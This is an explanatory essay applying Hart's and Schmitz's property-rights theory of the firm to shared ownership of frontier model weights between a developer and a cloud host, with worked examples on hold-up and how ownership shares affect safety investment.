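# Shared ownership of frontier model weights between developer and cloud host: does Hart's incomplete-contract theory predict balanced safety investment?

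## What is the hold-up problem, and why does Hart's theory make ownership the remedy?

A trained frontier AI model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. The company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the developer. Developers depend on cloud hosts, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, for the data centres they use to train models or serve them to customers. Some hosts also invest in the developers they serve, and some hold licences to the weights.

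Both companies can make a model safer. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, test it for harmful abilities before release, and study why it misbehaves. The host can secure its data centres, limit which employees can copy the weights, and watch its network for signs of theft or misuse. All of this is safety investment, meaning costly effort that lowers the chance of the model causing harm. Guarding the weights against theft or tampering is security work, and much of it falls to the host because the weights are stored on its machines.

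How much each company spends depends in part on how much of the benefit it expects to keep. The property-rights theory of the firm, which Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore developed from the mid-1980s onwards, is about this link. Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Bengt Holmström for work on contracts. The theory concerns parties who need the same asset, cannot write down everything they expect of each other, and must settle who will own it. Its founders wrote about coal mines, printing presses and yachts. Applying it to model weights extends their work, and each step of that extension needs an argument.

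Any arrangement can be judged by how close investment comes to the first best and by whether it is balanced. The first best is the pair of investments that would maximise the two companies' combined gain if they could contract on effort directly. Investment is balanced when each company invests the same percentage of its own first-best level. If the first-best levels are 200 for the developer and 50 for the host, spending of 100 and 25 is balanced but far too low.

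### Effort that no contract can specify

The developer and the cloud host can write some safety work into their contract. It can require encryption, a yearly audit or a fixed number of hours of testing, and a court can check whether the company delivered. But contracts are incomplete, meaning that they cannot specify every future event or every effort the parties should make. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes real contracts as "poorly worded, ambiguous" and full of omissions.

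*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the paper that began the formal theory, gives two reasons for gaps in contracts. An investment may be too complex to describe in advance, or it may consist of managerial effort that the other party can see but cannot prove to a court. Grossman and Hart explain that each possible future calls for its own set of actions, so a complete contract would have to describe every set. Once a particular future has arrived, only a few actions matter, and the parties can easily write them down. Security work looks similar, because nobody can list the right responses to an attack technique before it is invented, but the list is short the day after the attack.

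The difference between what a party can observe and what it can prove in court also matters. A developer's engineers can probably tell whether the host's security team is looking for flaws or just completing a checklist, but a judge would struggle to tell.

Most projects involve both effort that a contract can specify and effort that it can't. In Hart's main example, a power plant can promise in a contract to build next to a particular coal mine, but it may be unable to promise a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently. Where effort is contractible, the parties can fix the problem with an upfront payment, so ownership isn't needed as a remedy. Hart's theory is about the effort that isn't contractible. Critics doubt that there is as much of it as Hart supposed, and according to VoxEU, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to change the direction of his later research.

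The hold-up problem also requires the investment to be relationship-specific, meaning that it is worth more inside the relationship than outside it. Hart's *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* gives the examples of a firm that expands its capacity to satisfy one customer and a worker who trains on a particular set of machines. Before the investment, there may be plenty of competition, and a developer choosing a host can play several against each other. After the host has spent a year building protections around that developer's models and working habits, the two depend on each other much more, which changes how they bargain.

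### The hold-up problem

In Hart's example, a power plant signs a long-term contract with the mine next door that sets the quantity, quality and price of coal, but nobody can list every impurity the coal might contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, because high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine may be within its rights to supply it. The plant can pay the mine to switch to low-ash coal, but coal from anywhere else would be very expensive to transport, so the mine can demand a high price, which economists call hold-up.

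But the main harm comes earlier, when the parties decide what to invest. A plant owner who foresees the squeeze may build at an equal distance from several mines, accepting higher transport costs to avoid depending on one of them. The two sides always reach a deal in the end, but they lose the investment that one of them was afraid to make.

Suppose a cloud host can spend 60 on protecting a developer's model weights, and the protection adds 100 to what the two companies can earn together, for a net gain of 40. No contract can specify this kind of work, so the developer cannot safely pay for it in advance, because the host could take the money and do the minimum. The host must therefore spend first and bargain afterwards. By then it cannot recover the 60, and the two companies bargain only over how to divide the 100. If they split it evenly, the host receives 50 and loses 10 on the project.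 A host that foresees this does not invest, and both companies forgo the gain.

Ownership rights could let the host realise 40 of that value on its own, for instance by continuing to serve the protected model to its customers if talks with the developer collapse. That 40 is its default payoff, the amount a party gets if later bargaining fails. The host will not accept less than 40, so the two companies bargain over the other 60, which exists only if they cooperate, and each gets half. The host ends up with 40 + 30 = 70, which covers its cost of 60, so it invests. The developer gets 30 from the project instead of nothing.

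The host never collects the 40, because the companies still agree. Its ability to walk away only changes the terms. The amount of ownership the host needs depends on the cost. In this example, any default payoff above 20 is enough, because half of 120 is 60.

### Who moves when, and what each party keeps

The formal model puts these events in a fixed order. The parties first sign a contract that specifies only who owns the asset and any lump sum one pays the other for it. Each party then chooses its own investment, separately and at its own expense. Once the uncertainty is resolved, both can see what the other has done and what the asset now requires. They renegotiate, agree on the use that creates the most value, and divide the proceeds. Roider (2003), in *Asset Ownership and Contractibility of Interaction*, divides the same sequence into four dates: contract, investment, renegotiation,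 and finally production and payment.

Grossman and Hart separate specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual control rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies and then learns that a second run would sell. If the contract doesn't provide for a second run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. The printer may well agree to the extra run, but he will charge more for it if he owns the press.

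Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow ownership to a single power, the right to exclude others from the asset. For a file of weights, that would mean deciding who may run, copy or alter it. Their examples of assets include an insurance company's list of clients, so the asset need not be a machine.

They also distinguish control of an asset from a claim on its profits, even if the same people often hold both. A firm can buy a share of another firm's verifiable profit by contract without owning any of its assets. A cloud host that has a large equity stake in the developer or a share of its revenue, but no right to decide what happens to the weights, does not own them in Hart's sense.

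The even split in the example above is the Nash bargaining solution, under which each party receives its default payoff plus half of whatever agreement adds. Call the developer party A and the host party B. Let V be the total value if they agree, and d_A and d_B their default payoffs. Party A then receives

d_A + ½(V − d_A − d_B) = ½(V + d_A − d_B),

and party B receives ½(V + d_B − d_A). Roider writes the payoffs in this form, and the last term is worth noticing: anything that improves the other side's default payoff comes, at half rate, out of one's own pocket. With V = 100, a default payoff of 40 for the host and zero for the developer, the formula gives the host 70, as before.

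How much a party invests depends on what one more unit of effort brings it. If the developer's effort has no effect on what the host could do alone, d_B drops out of the calculation. The developer's incentive is then the average of its full return (what its effort adds to V) and its return without agreement (what its effort adds to d_A). Grossman and Hart derive this condition and point out that it is odd, because the investor gives half the weight to a breakdown that never happens.

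In the first best, a party would invest according to the full return alone. Effort usually achieves less after a breakdown than in cooperation, so the average is below the full return and the party invests too little. Hart and Moore prove that, under their assumptions, every party underinvests under any ownership arrangement. Ownership can reduce this underinvestment only by changing d_A and d_B.

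Only the part of the default payoff that grows with effort affects the incentive to invest. If the developer had to pay the host a termination fee of 40 whether or not the host had done any security work, the host would be richer, but its incentive to do the work would not change. In the hold-up example, the 40 strengthens that incentive because the host can earn it only if it has protected the model.

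The theory does not always predict underinvestment. Hart and Moore assume that effort yields a higher return when the investor has more people and assets to work with. But if some effort yields more outside the relationship than inside it, a party can overinvest to improve its bargaining position, and withholding assets from that party may then help. An example would be a host that put its best engineers on tools for running the model without the developer's help.

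### Who should own the asset

Ownership involves a trade-off because giving one party control takes it away from another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the plain-language background to Hart's prize, explains that decision rights strengthen the incentives of the party that holds them and weaken those of the party that does not. If the power plant buys the coal mine, it no longer risks being charged high prices for coal and can safely build next door. But the mine's manager, who used to own it, now needs permission to try a better way of running it. Because the new owner can demand part of the gain in return, she will come up with fewer improvements, or at least put less work into them.

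The party whose uncontractible investment matters more should therefore own the asset. Hart and Moore show that if only one party invests, it should own everything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of an inventor who needs a machine and a distribution channel, and who may do best to own both, even with no expertise in production or distribution. Grossman and Hart also consider how much each party's earnings depend on the use of the residual rights. If the host's earnings hardly depend on it, the developer can hold all the rights and the result will be close to the first best, because the host's incentives barely weaken.

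An owner who takes control cannot credibly promise to leave the other party alone, because the promise would have to cover the decisions that the contract could not list. A credible promise would give both parties good incentives, but the other party knows that an owner with the power to intervene when it is useful can also use that power merely for profit.

The theory also fits developers and cloud hosts less well because they are very large companies. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, report the criticism that it seems to describe owner-managed firms better than big corporations. When two large companies merge, the chief executives often have no substantial ownership rights before or after. In the theory, individuals make the investments, whereas a whole organisation builds a data centre. Treating "the developer" as one investor with one set of incentives is therefore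 a substantial simplification.

Hart and Moore partly address this, because their model includes employees. An employee who needs an asset to be productive has to bargain with whoever controls it. If firm 1 takes over firm 2, firm 2's staff may gain, because one boss now controls access to both firms' assets. They lose if their old boss was indispensable, because they must then bargain with two people to get anything done. Transferring the weights to the cloud host could therefore help or hurt a researcher at an AI developer, depending on how replaceable the developer's leadership is.

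An indispensable party may be the better owner even when someone else makes the important investment. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer in those waters. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would leave him 80, less than he spent, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement only from the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. A two-way split would give him 120, so he learns it.

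Chef ownership would give the chef the same incentive to invest. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on learning the history of the local islands, which adds another 240 in value. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has to split that 240 three ways and gets only 80, so the skipper doesn't invest. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each get 120, and both invest. The tycoon should therefore own the yacht even though he invests nothing, because everybody has to bargain with him anyway and giving it to anyone else would only add another party to the bargaining.

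If a model could not be run safely, or improved, without the people who built it, the same reasoning would favour the developer. Hart gives the example of buying a mine whose manager is irreplaceable. The purchase is not worth much, because she can hold up the new owner by demanding an enormous salary. Hart and Moore find that ownership makes no difference when every party is indispensable to every asset. Nobody can do anything alone, so each party's return without agreement is zero whoever owns the assets. If a developer and a host truly could not replace each other, reallocating the weights would therefore not change their incentives.

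Hart and Moore show that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. They split the yacht into a galley and a hull. Suppose the chef, the skipper and the tycoon can each take an action worth 240, and other customers are now available. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's agreement to use the boat, so each gets 120 from his own action. The tycoon needs agreement from both and gets 80. If the chef owns the hull as well, he gets the full 240 from his action, the skipper still gets 120, and the tycoon gets 120 because he has one fewer person to deal with. Nobody's incentive falls, because the skipper could not have sailed the hull without the galley anyway.

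Hart and Moore's list of everyday cases includes a lock and its key. An encrypted copy of the weights and its decryption key are about the closest equivalent in software. Security engineers may have good reasons for leaving the file with one company and the key with another, but on Hart and Moore's assumptions, this split does not improve bargaining incentives.

### Human capital, physical capital and the case against joint ownership

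Giving one party the file and the other the key amounts to joint ownership, which in this literature means that each party can veto any use of the asset. Neither can use it alone, so both default payoffs are zero. Hart and Moore prove that joint ownership is never the best arrangement if investment is in human capital.

The argument depends on what counts as human capital. An investment is in human capital if, after the relationship breaks down, the owner of the asset cannot use the result without the investor. If the owner can still use it, the investment was in physical capital. Hart and Moore build the human-capital case into their model by assuming that a party's extra effort adds value only to groups that include that party. The underlying reason, given by Moore (1991) in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, is that human capital is inalienable, so nobody can buy or sell it, and people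 influence one another through control over other assets.

Schmitz (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives*, classes technological improvements to an asset as physical capital. Human capital includes ideas about how best to commercialise the asset, or any know-how that a party would keep to itself after a quarrel. An investment can also combine the two, and the embodied fraction, λ, is the part that stays in the asset and remains usable by the asset's owner, while the rest leaves with the investor. By this test, a change to the weights that makes a model refuse a dangerous request could count as physical capital, though it is intangible.

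When investments are in human capital, Hart's theory implies that joint ownership is worse than giving one party the whole asset. Under joint ownership, each party can veto the asset's use. If the developer becomes the sole owner, it can use the asset without the host's consent, so its incentive to invest rises. The host still can't use the asset alone, so its incentive stays the same. Since both were investing too little, the developer's extra investment makes the pair better off.

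The second step fails with physical capital because the host's work stays in the asset. Under developer ownership, that work raises the developer's default payoff, d_A, which is subtracted in the host's formula. The host's effort therefore strengthens the developer's bargaining position at the host's expense. Giving each party a veto removes this penalty. Hart and Moore mention the exception in a footnote about two people who build something together to sell. If one of them will own it and keep the proceeds, the other has no reason to help.

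Schmitz (2013), in *Investments in Physical Capital, Relationship-Specificity, and the Property Rights Approach*, works out the formulas for both kinds of capital. Let the two parties be equally productive, let each unit of investment add one unit of joint value, and let the cost of investing an amount x be ½x². The first best is then an investment of 1 by each. Suppose an owner who has to go it alone can realise a share k of the value available to it. Under developer ownership the developer invests ½(1 + k), whichever kind of capital is involved. The host invests ½ if its work is human capital, and only ½(1 − k) if it is physical. Under joint ownership each invests ½. Setting k at 0.4, to match the hold-up example, gives these results:

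| Ownership | Kind of investment | Developer, % of first best | Host, % of first best | Combined gain (first best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns | Human capital | 70 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Joint, two vetoes | Human capital | 50 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Developer owns | Physical capital | 70 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Joint, two vetoes | Physical capital | 50 | 50 | 0.75 |

Host ownership reverses the two parties' positions. Joint ownership is perfectly balanced in both cases, but it is the worse choice in the human-capital case. An arrangement can achieve balance without efficiency by discouraging both parties' investment equally.

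The case for vetoes is fragile even with physical capital. Schmitz shows that when one party is more productive, joint ownership is best only if k is above a threshold, which rises as the productivity gap widens. The threshold is about 0.21 when the host is 90 per cent as productive as the developer, and about 0.685 when it is 70 per cent as productive. Below the threshold, the developer should own the asset. If the parties can also choose how specific to make their investments, joint ownership is never optimal. They do better if the more productive party owns the asset and the work is designed to lose some value without the other's help, because the non-owner then has less reason to fear strengthening the owner's bargaining position. Schmitz notes that economists, himself included, have justified joint ownership on other grounds, such as repeated dealings, private information or a different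 bargaining rule.

Two parties can also divide an asset without each holding a veto. In another footnote, Hart and Moore consider one asset that two investors both need, where each could manage without the other. A sole owner gets the full return on its effort and the other party gets half. If the contract instead lets a coin toss decide later who will own the asset, each expects three quarters, the average of the two. With the costs used in the table, the coin toss produces a combined gain of about 0.94, compared with 0.875 for a sole owner and 0.75 for two vetoes, and it is also balanced. Companies would not need an actual coin toss, because, as Schmitz points out, holding half of the asset is equivalent for parties who are indifferent to risk.

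## What does Schmitz's result on shared ownership add?

In his 2017 paper, Schmitz works out which split of an asset, equal or unequal, gives two parties the best incentives to invest. He defines shared ownership as each party holding a fraction of the asset and keeping that fraction if bargaining fails, so neither has a veto. He borrowed this definition from research on how business partnerships dissolve, because Hart's definition equates ownership with control, and a veto is hard to divide into fractions.

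Schmitz had research joint ventures in mind and started from a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a research unit and a customer both work towards an innovation that only the customer can sell. The customer should end up with the innovation, but it can still be best for the research unit to own it at first, because ownership gives the unit a reason to do the research. Schmitz lets both parties have some use for the asset and lets them divide it.

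### The model

The developer is party A and owns a share r of the asset. The host is party B and owns the remaining 1 − r. Their valuations, v_A and v_B, are what one unit of investment is worth in each party's hands. The developer invests an amount a at a cost of ½c_A·a², and the host invests b at a cost of ½c_B·b². A party with a lower c is better at investing. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit costs more than the one before.

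If the two agree, the party with the higher valuation buys the other out and can use the work both have done. The joint value is then max(v_A, v_B)·(a + b). Schmitz assumes that a single final owner is always the most efficient outcome, so any benefit from sharing ownership at the start must come from incentives. This assumption fits a factory better than model weights, because two companies can run copies of the same weights at once.

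If they don't agree, each has only its share, and the default payoffs are

d_A = v_A · r · (a + λ_B·b)

d_B = v_B · (1 − r) · (b + λ_A·a)

Here λ_A and λ_B are the fractions of the developer's and the host's work, respectively, that are embodied in physical capital, and the rest is human capital.

A share in this sense also differs from company stock, because each party's default payoff depends on its own valuation. A host with 30 per cent of the weights gets 30 per cent of what it could earn by using them itself, whatever the developer earns. A weighted coin toss would again work as well as a share. When nobody knows the valuations yet, one party can instead hold an option to buy the asset at a price fixed in advance.

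### How the share determines investment

Nash bargaining gives the developer ½(V + d_A − d_B), where V is the joint value. One more unit of developer effort adds max(v_A, v_B) to V. It adds v_A·r to the developer's own default payoff, and it adds v_B(1 − r)λ_A to the host's, because part of the work stays in the host's share. The developer keeps investing until half the net sum of these equals the cost of one more unit, which is c_A·a. The same steps give the host's investment:

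a(r) = [max(v_A, v_B) + v_A·r − v_B(1 − r)λ_A] / 2c_A

b(r) = [max(v_A, v_B) + v_B(1 − r) − v_A·r·λ_B] / 2c_B

The first-best investment is max(v_A, v_B)/c_A for the developer and max(v_A, v_B)/c_B for the host. Without the last two terms in the brackets, each party would invest half of its first-best amount. The middle term is a reward for owning part of the asset, and the last is a penalty for doing work that the other party could keep.

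Schmitz's Lemma 1 follows directly. Neither party invests more than the first-best amount, because the reward never exceeds max(v_A, v_B). Each party's investment always rises with its share, because a larger share increases the reward and reduces the penalty. Giving the developer a larger share therefore weakens the host's incentive to invest, so the choice of r depends on how much each party's investment changes and what that change is worth.

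### If only one party can own the asset

Schmitz begins with sole ownership, where r is either 0 or 1. If the valuations are equal and the work is equally embodied on both sides, the party with the lower investment costs should own the asset (Proposition 1). Hart's theory leads to much the same conclusion.

When the parties' valuations differ, who should own the asset depends on the type of investment. If costs are equal and all the investment is in human capital, the party with the higher valuation should own the asset from the start. If all the investment is in physical capital, the party with the lower valuation should own it, even though that party will later sell the asset (Proposition 2).

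Suppose the developer can earn 2 from each unit of investment and the host only 1, with both cost parameters set at 1. If the developer owns the weights and the host's work stays in them, the developer can use that work without a deal. The host then has nothing to bargain with, so it invests nothing, while the developer invests 2. If the host owns the weights, it can't make the best use of them, so the two have a reason to trade, and the host can expect half the gain from trade. The host now invests 1.5 and the developer 0.5. Total investment is 2 either way, but the combined gain (joint value less both parties' costs) rises from 2 to 2.75 because the investment is split more evenly.

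The party that values the project less can be the better owner even if it is also the less efficient investor. With these valuations, under Schmitz's condition, the host should own the weights unless its costs are more than about 67 per cent higher than the developer's. Schmitz compares this to a bank loan that lets the bank seize a borrower's assets. Banks are usually worse than borrowers at managing those assets, but the two sides renegotiate before the bank has to manage them.

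Proposition 3 covers the case in which one party's work is human capital and the other's is physical capital. If their costs are equal, the party whose work stays in the asset should own it, regardless of each party's valuation.

### Why rising costs favour sharing

Now let r take any value between 0 and 1. Setting both valuations and both costs at 1 gives the simplest comparison:

| Kind of investment | Ownership | Developer invests | Host invests | Combined gain |
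|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Half shares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Developer owns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Two vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Half shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Developer owns | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Two vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Either | First best | 1 | 1 | 1 |

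With human capital, half shares and sole ownership produce the same total investment, 1.5, but half shares are better because each additional unit of investment costs a party more than the last. Raising the developer's investment from 0.75 to 1 costs about 0.22, while raising the host's from 0.5 to 0.75 costs about 0.16 and adds just as much value. Moving that quarter unit from the developer to the host therefore saves about 0.06, which is the whole difference between the two rows.

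Schmitz notes that the argument also works if costs are constant but each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. This seems plausible for a lot of security work, where the first few fixes close the most obvious holes.

Shared ownership works less well for projects that a company either does in full or not at all. In the earlier hold-up example, the host needed a default payoff above 20 to make its project worthwhile, and full control gave it 40. A half share would give it 20, so it would only break even, and a 40 per cent share would leave it 2 short of breaking even. Dividing an asset can therefore leave both parties with slightly too little to make investing worthwhile.

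Proposition 4 describes the best ownership split in three cases. With equal valuations and equally embodied work, the developer's share should be c_B/(c_A + c_B), so the party with lower investment costs gets more. When costs are equal, the party with the higher valuation should get more than half if the investments are in human capital and less than half if they are in physical capital.

Proposition 5 shows that sole ownership is best only when the owner has the lower valuation and is much the better investor. If all investment is in physical capital, for instance, a party with a third of the other's valuation should own everything only if its costs are no more than half the other's. If all investment is in human capital, the sole owner's costs must be below a quarter of the other party's, whatever the valuations. So in this model a developer that can earn more from the weights than its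 host should never start out owning all of them. On the usual reading of Hart, by contrast, the party with the more important investment should own the whole asset.

### When one party has more use for the asset

The example with valuations of 2 and 1 shows how much depends on where the work ends up. In the first best, each party invests 2.

| Kind of investment | Ownership | Developer, % of first best | Host, % of first best | Combined gain (first best = 4) |
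|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Developer holds 60% (best) | 80 | 60 | 3.60 |
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Developer holds 33% | 67 | 67 | 3.56 |
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Developer owns | 100 | 50 | 3.50 |
| Human capital (λ = 0) | Two vetoes | 50 | 50 | 3.00 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Developer holds 33% (best) | 50 | 50 | 3.00 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Host owns | 25 | 75 | 2.75 |
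| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Developer owns | 100 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Physical capital (λ = 1) | Two vetoes | 50 | 50 | 3.00 |

With human capital, the best split gives the developer 60 per cent, and the developer invests 1.6 and the host 1.2. Moving another 10 percentage points of ownership to the developer would raise its investment by 0.1 and lower the host's by only 0.05. The developer responds twice as strongly because each point of ownership is worth twice as much to it, so it should hold more than half, up to the point where the rising cost of its investment cancels the advantage.

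With physical capital, the same 10 points would raise the developer's investment by 0.15 and lower the host's by 0.15. Changing the ownership split now only moves investment from one company to the other, so the best split is the one that makes their investments equal. The developer's share counts for twice as much in the bargaining, so the developer should own one third and the host two thirds, in which case each invests 1.

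According to Schmitz's general formula, the developer's best share in this example falls below half once just over a fifth of each party's work stays in the asset. At λ = ½, that share is about 41 per cent.

### The best share and the balanced share

The condition for balanced investment can be derived from Schmitz's formulas, though he doesn't address balance himself. Dividing each party's investment by its first-best level cancels out the costs. If the work is equally embodied on both sides, the two ratios are equal when v_A·r = v_B(1 − r), so the balanced developer share is v_B/(v_A + v_B). Unlike this share, the best share depends on costs, so there is no general reason for the two to match.

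In the human-capital example, the balanced share is one third and the best share is 60 per cent. Using the balanced share would lower the combined gain only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.56. The gap in effort is larger. At the best share, the developer makes 80 per cent of its first-best effort and the host makes 60 per cent.

Unequal costs have a similar effect. Suppose both valuations are 1 but the host's costs are three times the developer's. The developer should then hold 75 per cent of the asset. If the work is human capital, the developer invests 87.5 per cent of its first best and the host 62.5 per cent. If the work is physical capital, the figures are 75 and 25 per cent. On these assumptions, no other split of the asset would do better overall, so a regulator could not infer that the contract was badly designed just because the host did a quarter of what it ideally should.

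Investment can also be balanced but very low. In the physical-capital example, the best share balances investment perfectly, but each company invests only half of what it should, and no other share raises the total. With equal costs and λ = 1, the reward in one company's formula equals the penalty in the other's, so total investment is always max(v_A, v_B)/c, which is half the first-best total. (One of Schmitz's footnotes gives half this figure, which doesn't match his formulas.) Even when costs differ, the two companies' percentages of first best always add up to 100, so one can reach 70% only if the other drops to 30%.

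Whether work stays in the asset therefore matters more than how the parties divide the asset. Schmitz points out that the combined gain never rises when more of the work is embodied in the asset, and that parties who could choose would put all their effort into human capital. This preference is awkward for safety, because a company has more incentive to build a protection that would disappear if the company left, but losing that protection makes the model less safe after a split.

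### Why vetoes never beat a well-chosen share

Vetoes remove both the rewards and the penalties, so each party invests half its first-best amount, regardless of the valuations or the kind of work it does.

A share of v_B/(v_A + v_B) does at least as well as vetoes (Proposition 6). It makes the two parties' stakes equally strong, so if all the work is physical capital, each party's reward exactly cancels its penalty and it invests what it would have invested under vetoes. If any of the work is human capital, the penalty shrinks but the reward doesn't, so the party doing that work invests more. With valuations of 2 and 1 and all the work in human capital, this share raises each party's investment from 1 to 1.33, although a 60 per cent developer share would be better still.

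Schmitz's result on shared ownership weakens the one justification for vetoes that Hart and Moore had left open. In 2013 Schmitz found that vetoes can be best for physical capital with low relationship-specificity, but he compared them only with sole ownership. Vetoes are no longer best once the model includes shares, because half shares give both parties exactly the same incentives as vetoes, and giving the more productive party a larger share does better still.

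Shared ownership can also replace the 2013 paper's odd remedy of designing work that loses value if the parties separate. When the host is 70 per cent as productive as the developer, that remedy requires the developer to own the asset and both parties to choose work that the developer could exploit alone at only 34 per cent of its full value. Giving the developer a share of about 67 per cent leads to the same two investments with work that keeps all its value.

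### When the parties don't know each other's valuations

Schmitz assumes both companies know what the asset is worth to each of them. Economists who drop this assumption have found a separate reason to share ownership. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study partners who each know only their own valuation and want the asset to go to whoever values it most. Their model draws each valuation independently from the same probability distribution and does not include investment.

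They prove that partners with equal shares can always reach that outcome, but that a sole owner and a buyer will fail to reach it in some cases. A sole owner knows it will be the seller, so it overstates what the asset is worth, while the buyer understates it, and some worthwhile sales fall through. A partner with half the asset may end up buying or selling, so it is less tempted to mislead in one direction.

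Cramton and colleagues also describe an auction that works. Each of two equal partners submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the partners value the whole asset at 0.8 and 0.4. Their best bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays 0.24 for a half share that it values at 0.4 and the other values at 0.2. The familiar clause in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell does worse, because the partner naming the price usually has a reason not to name its true valuation.

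In this two-partner case, an efficient breakup is possible with unequal shares, as long as neither partner holds more than 79 per cent. The developer shares of 60 and 33 per cent in Schmitz's example would both qualify, although the comparison is rough because his parties have unequal valuations and know them.

Schmitz (2008), in *Joint ownership and the hold-up problem under asymmetric information*, finds that joint ownership, which gives each party a veto, can also be best when each party privately knows what it could earn alone. A party may spend money to acquire that knowledge, which helps it bargain but adds nothing to the joint value. In Schmitz (2006), *Information Gathering, Transaction Costs, and the Property Rights Approach*, this waste can make it best for one party to own the asset even though the other is indispensable. A cloud host that can see how heavily customers use a model,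 or a developer that knows what its next model can do, could well have such private information.

### Other reasons for vetoes

The parties' wealth matters too. In *Incomplete Contracts, Limited Liability, and the Optimality of Joint Ownership*, Schmitz (2019) considers a customer and a research firm that has no money and so can't pay a penalty if it fails. The customer can motivate the firm only with a bonus for success. The more likely the firm is to succeed without trying hard, the bigger that bonus has to be, and the more profit the firm makes.

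Suppose hard work costs the firm 1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while slacking succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Schmitz's formula gives the firm an expected profit of 1. If the firm could reorganise the project so that slacking succeeded 60 per cent of the time, its profit would rise to 3. If the customer could reorganise it so that slacking succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the firm's profit would fall to 0.33. Schmitz's example of such a change is altering the mix of experienced and inexperienced researchers on a drug project. Neither change affects the outcome, because the firm works hard anyway. But if each costs 0.5, a firm that is sole owner will waste that money on the first change, and a customer that is sole owner will waste it on the second.

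Giving each firm a veto prevents both changes, but shares might not, because a firm with an even chance of ending up in control would still expect to gain 1 by spending 0.5. This is an exception to the rule that a well-chosen share is at least as good as a veto, but it applies only when one party has no wealth. That could be true of a small start-up, but not of a leading AI developer or a large cloud company.

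Lemma 1 can also fail under limited liability. Schmitz (2012), in *The Hold-Up Problem, Innovations, and Limited Liability*, shows that an inventor without wealth may invest too much, because a project that costs more to develop brings a larger bonus. In his example, a high-quality innovation adds 3 to the parties' combined gain but about 4.1 to the inventor's own payoff if the customer has all the bargaining power. Giving the inventor more bargaining power would therefore reduce its effort.

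Müller and Schmitz, in *Transaction Costs and the Property Rights Approach*, find that when bargaining is costly, giving each party a veto can be better than any other arrangement. Parties who can do nothing alone gain more from a deal, so they are more willing to pay the cost of negotiating one. Schmitz (2023), in *Completely Relationship-Specific Investments, Transaction Costs, and the Property Rights Theory*, adds that a party may overinvest to make the other willing to negotiate. In one of his cases, investment reaches 1.46, compared with a first-best level of 1, but if negotiating becomes any more costly, the party invests nothing.

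Long relationships change the problem again, because a party that cuts corners can lose the other's cooperation later. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, argues that an arrangement with terrible incentives in a single deal can be useful in a repeated one, since falling back on it is a severe punishment. But the same arrangement also makes cheating more tempting, so it could help or hurt overall. She finds that joint ownership is best when investment responds little to incentives, and that this often remains true if the parties can renegotiate who owns what.

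Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, object that partners who fall out usually separate instead of continuing to work together badly. Vetoes still help in their model, but for a different reason. Former partners must bargain over a jointly owned asset before anyone can use it, and patient partners behave well to avoid that bargaining. The argument could also apply to shares if they were equally hard to undo, but Blonski and Herbold compare vetoes only with private ownership.

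Repeated investment can make joint ownership work better, even without reputations. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2004), in *Joint Ownership And Incomplete Contracts*, study parties whose investments are perfect substitutes, so that only the total matters. In a single round, joint ownership is never best, even with physical capital. If the parties can invest and produce a surplus twice, joint ownership may bring first-best investment in the first round. Noldeke and Schmidt, in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, study cases where one party invests before the other. They find that in many of these cases, including investment in physical capital, both parties invest at the first-best level if one owns the firm and the other holds an option to buy it later at a set price. This arrangement needs neither vetoes nor fixed shares.

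The exception closest to model weights concerns know-how. In *Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts*, Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999) let each party choose how much to teach the other as well as how much to invest. They also consider an asset, such as a patent, that both parties can use at once. If there is nothing to teach, the best arrangement is to let both use it freely, because each then has an owner's incentive to invest. But if there is, free use can be the worst arrangement. Whatever one party teaches helps the other more after a split than during the partnership, so neither shares what it knows. If each can veto the other's use of the asset, both disclose everything. They also invest more if shared knowledge makes each party's own effort productive enough.

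A developer and a host that each hold a working copy of the weights are in a similar position to the two patent users, because each can carry on alone, which encourages its own effort. But a developer that explains how its safeguards work, or a host that explains how it detects intruders, also helps the other company manage without it. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2001), in *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances*, find that the best ownership of a patent-like asset may change over time, because the arrangement that persuades firms to share what they know may not be the one that makes them work hardest, and a firm can't take back know-how once it has shared it.

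## Has the theory held up in experiments and in real partnerships?

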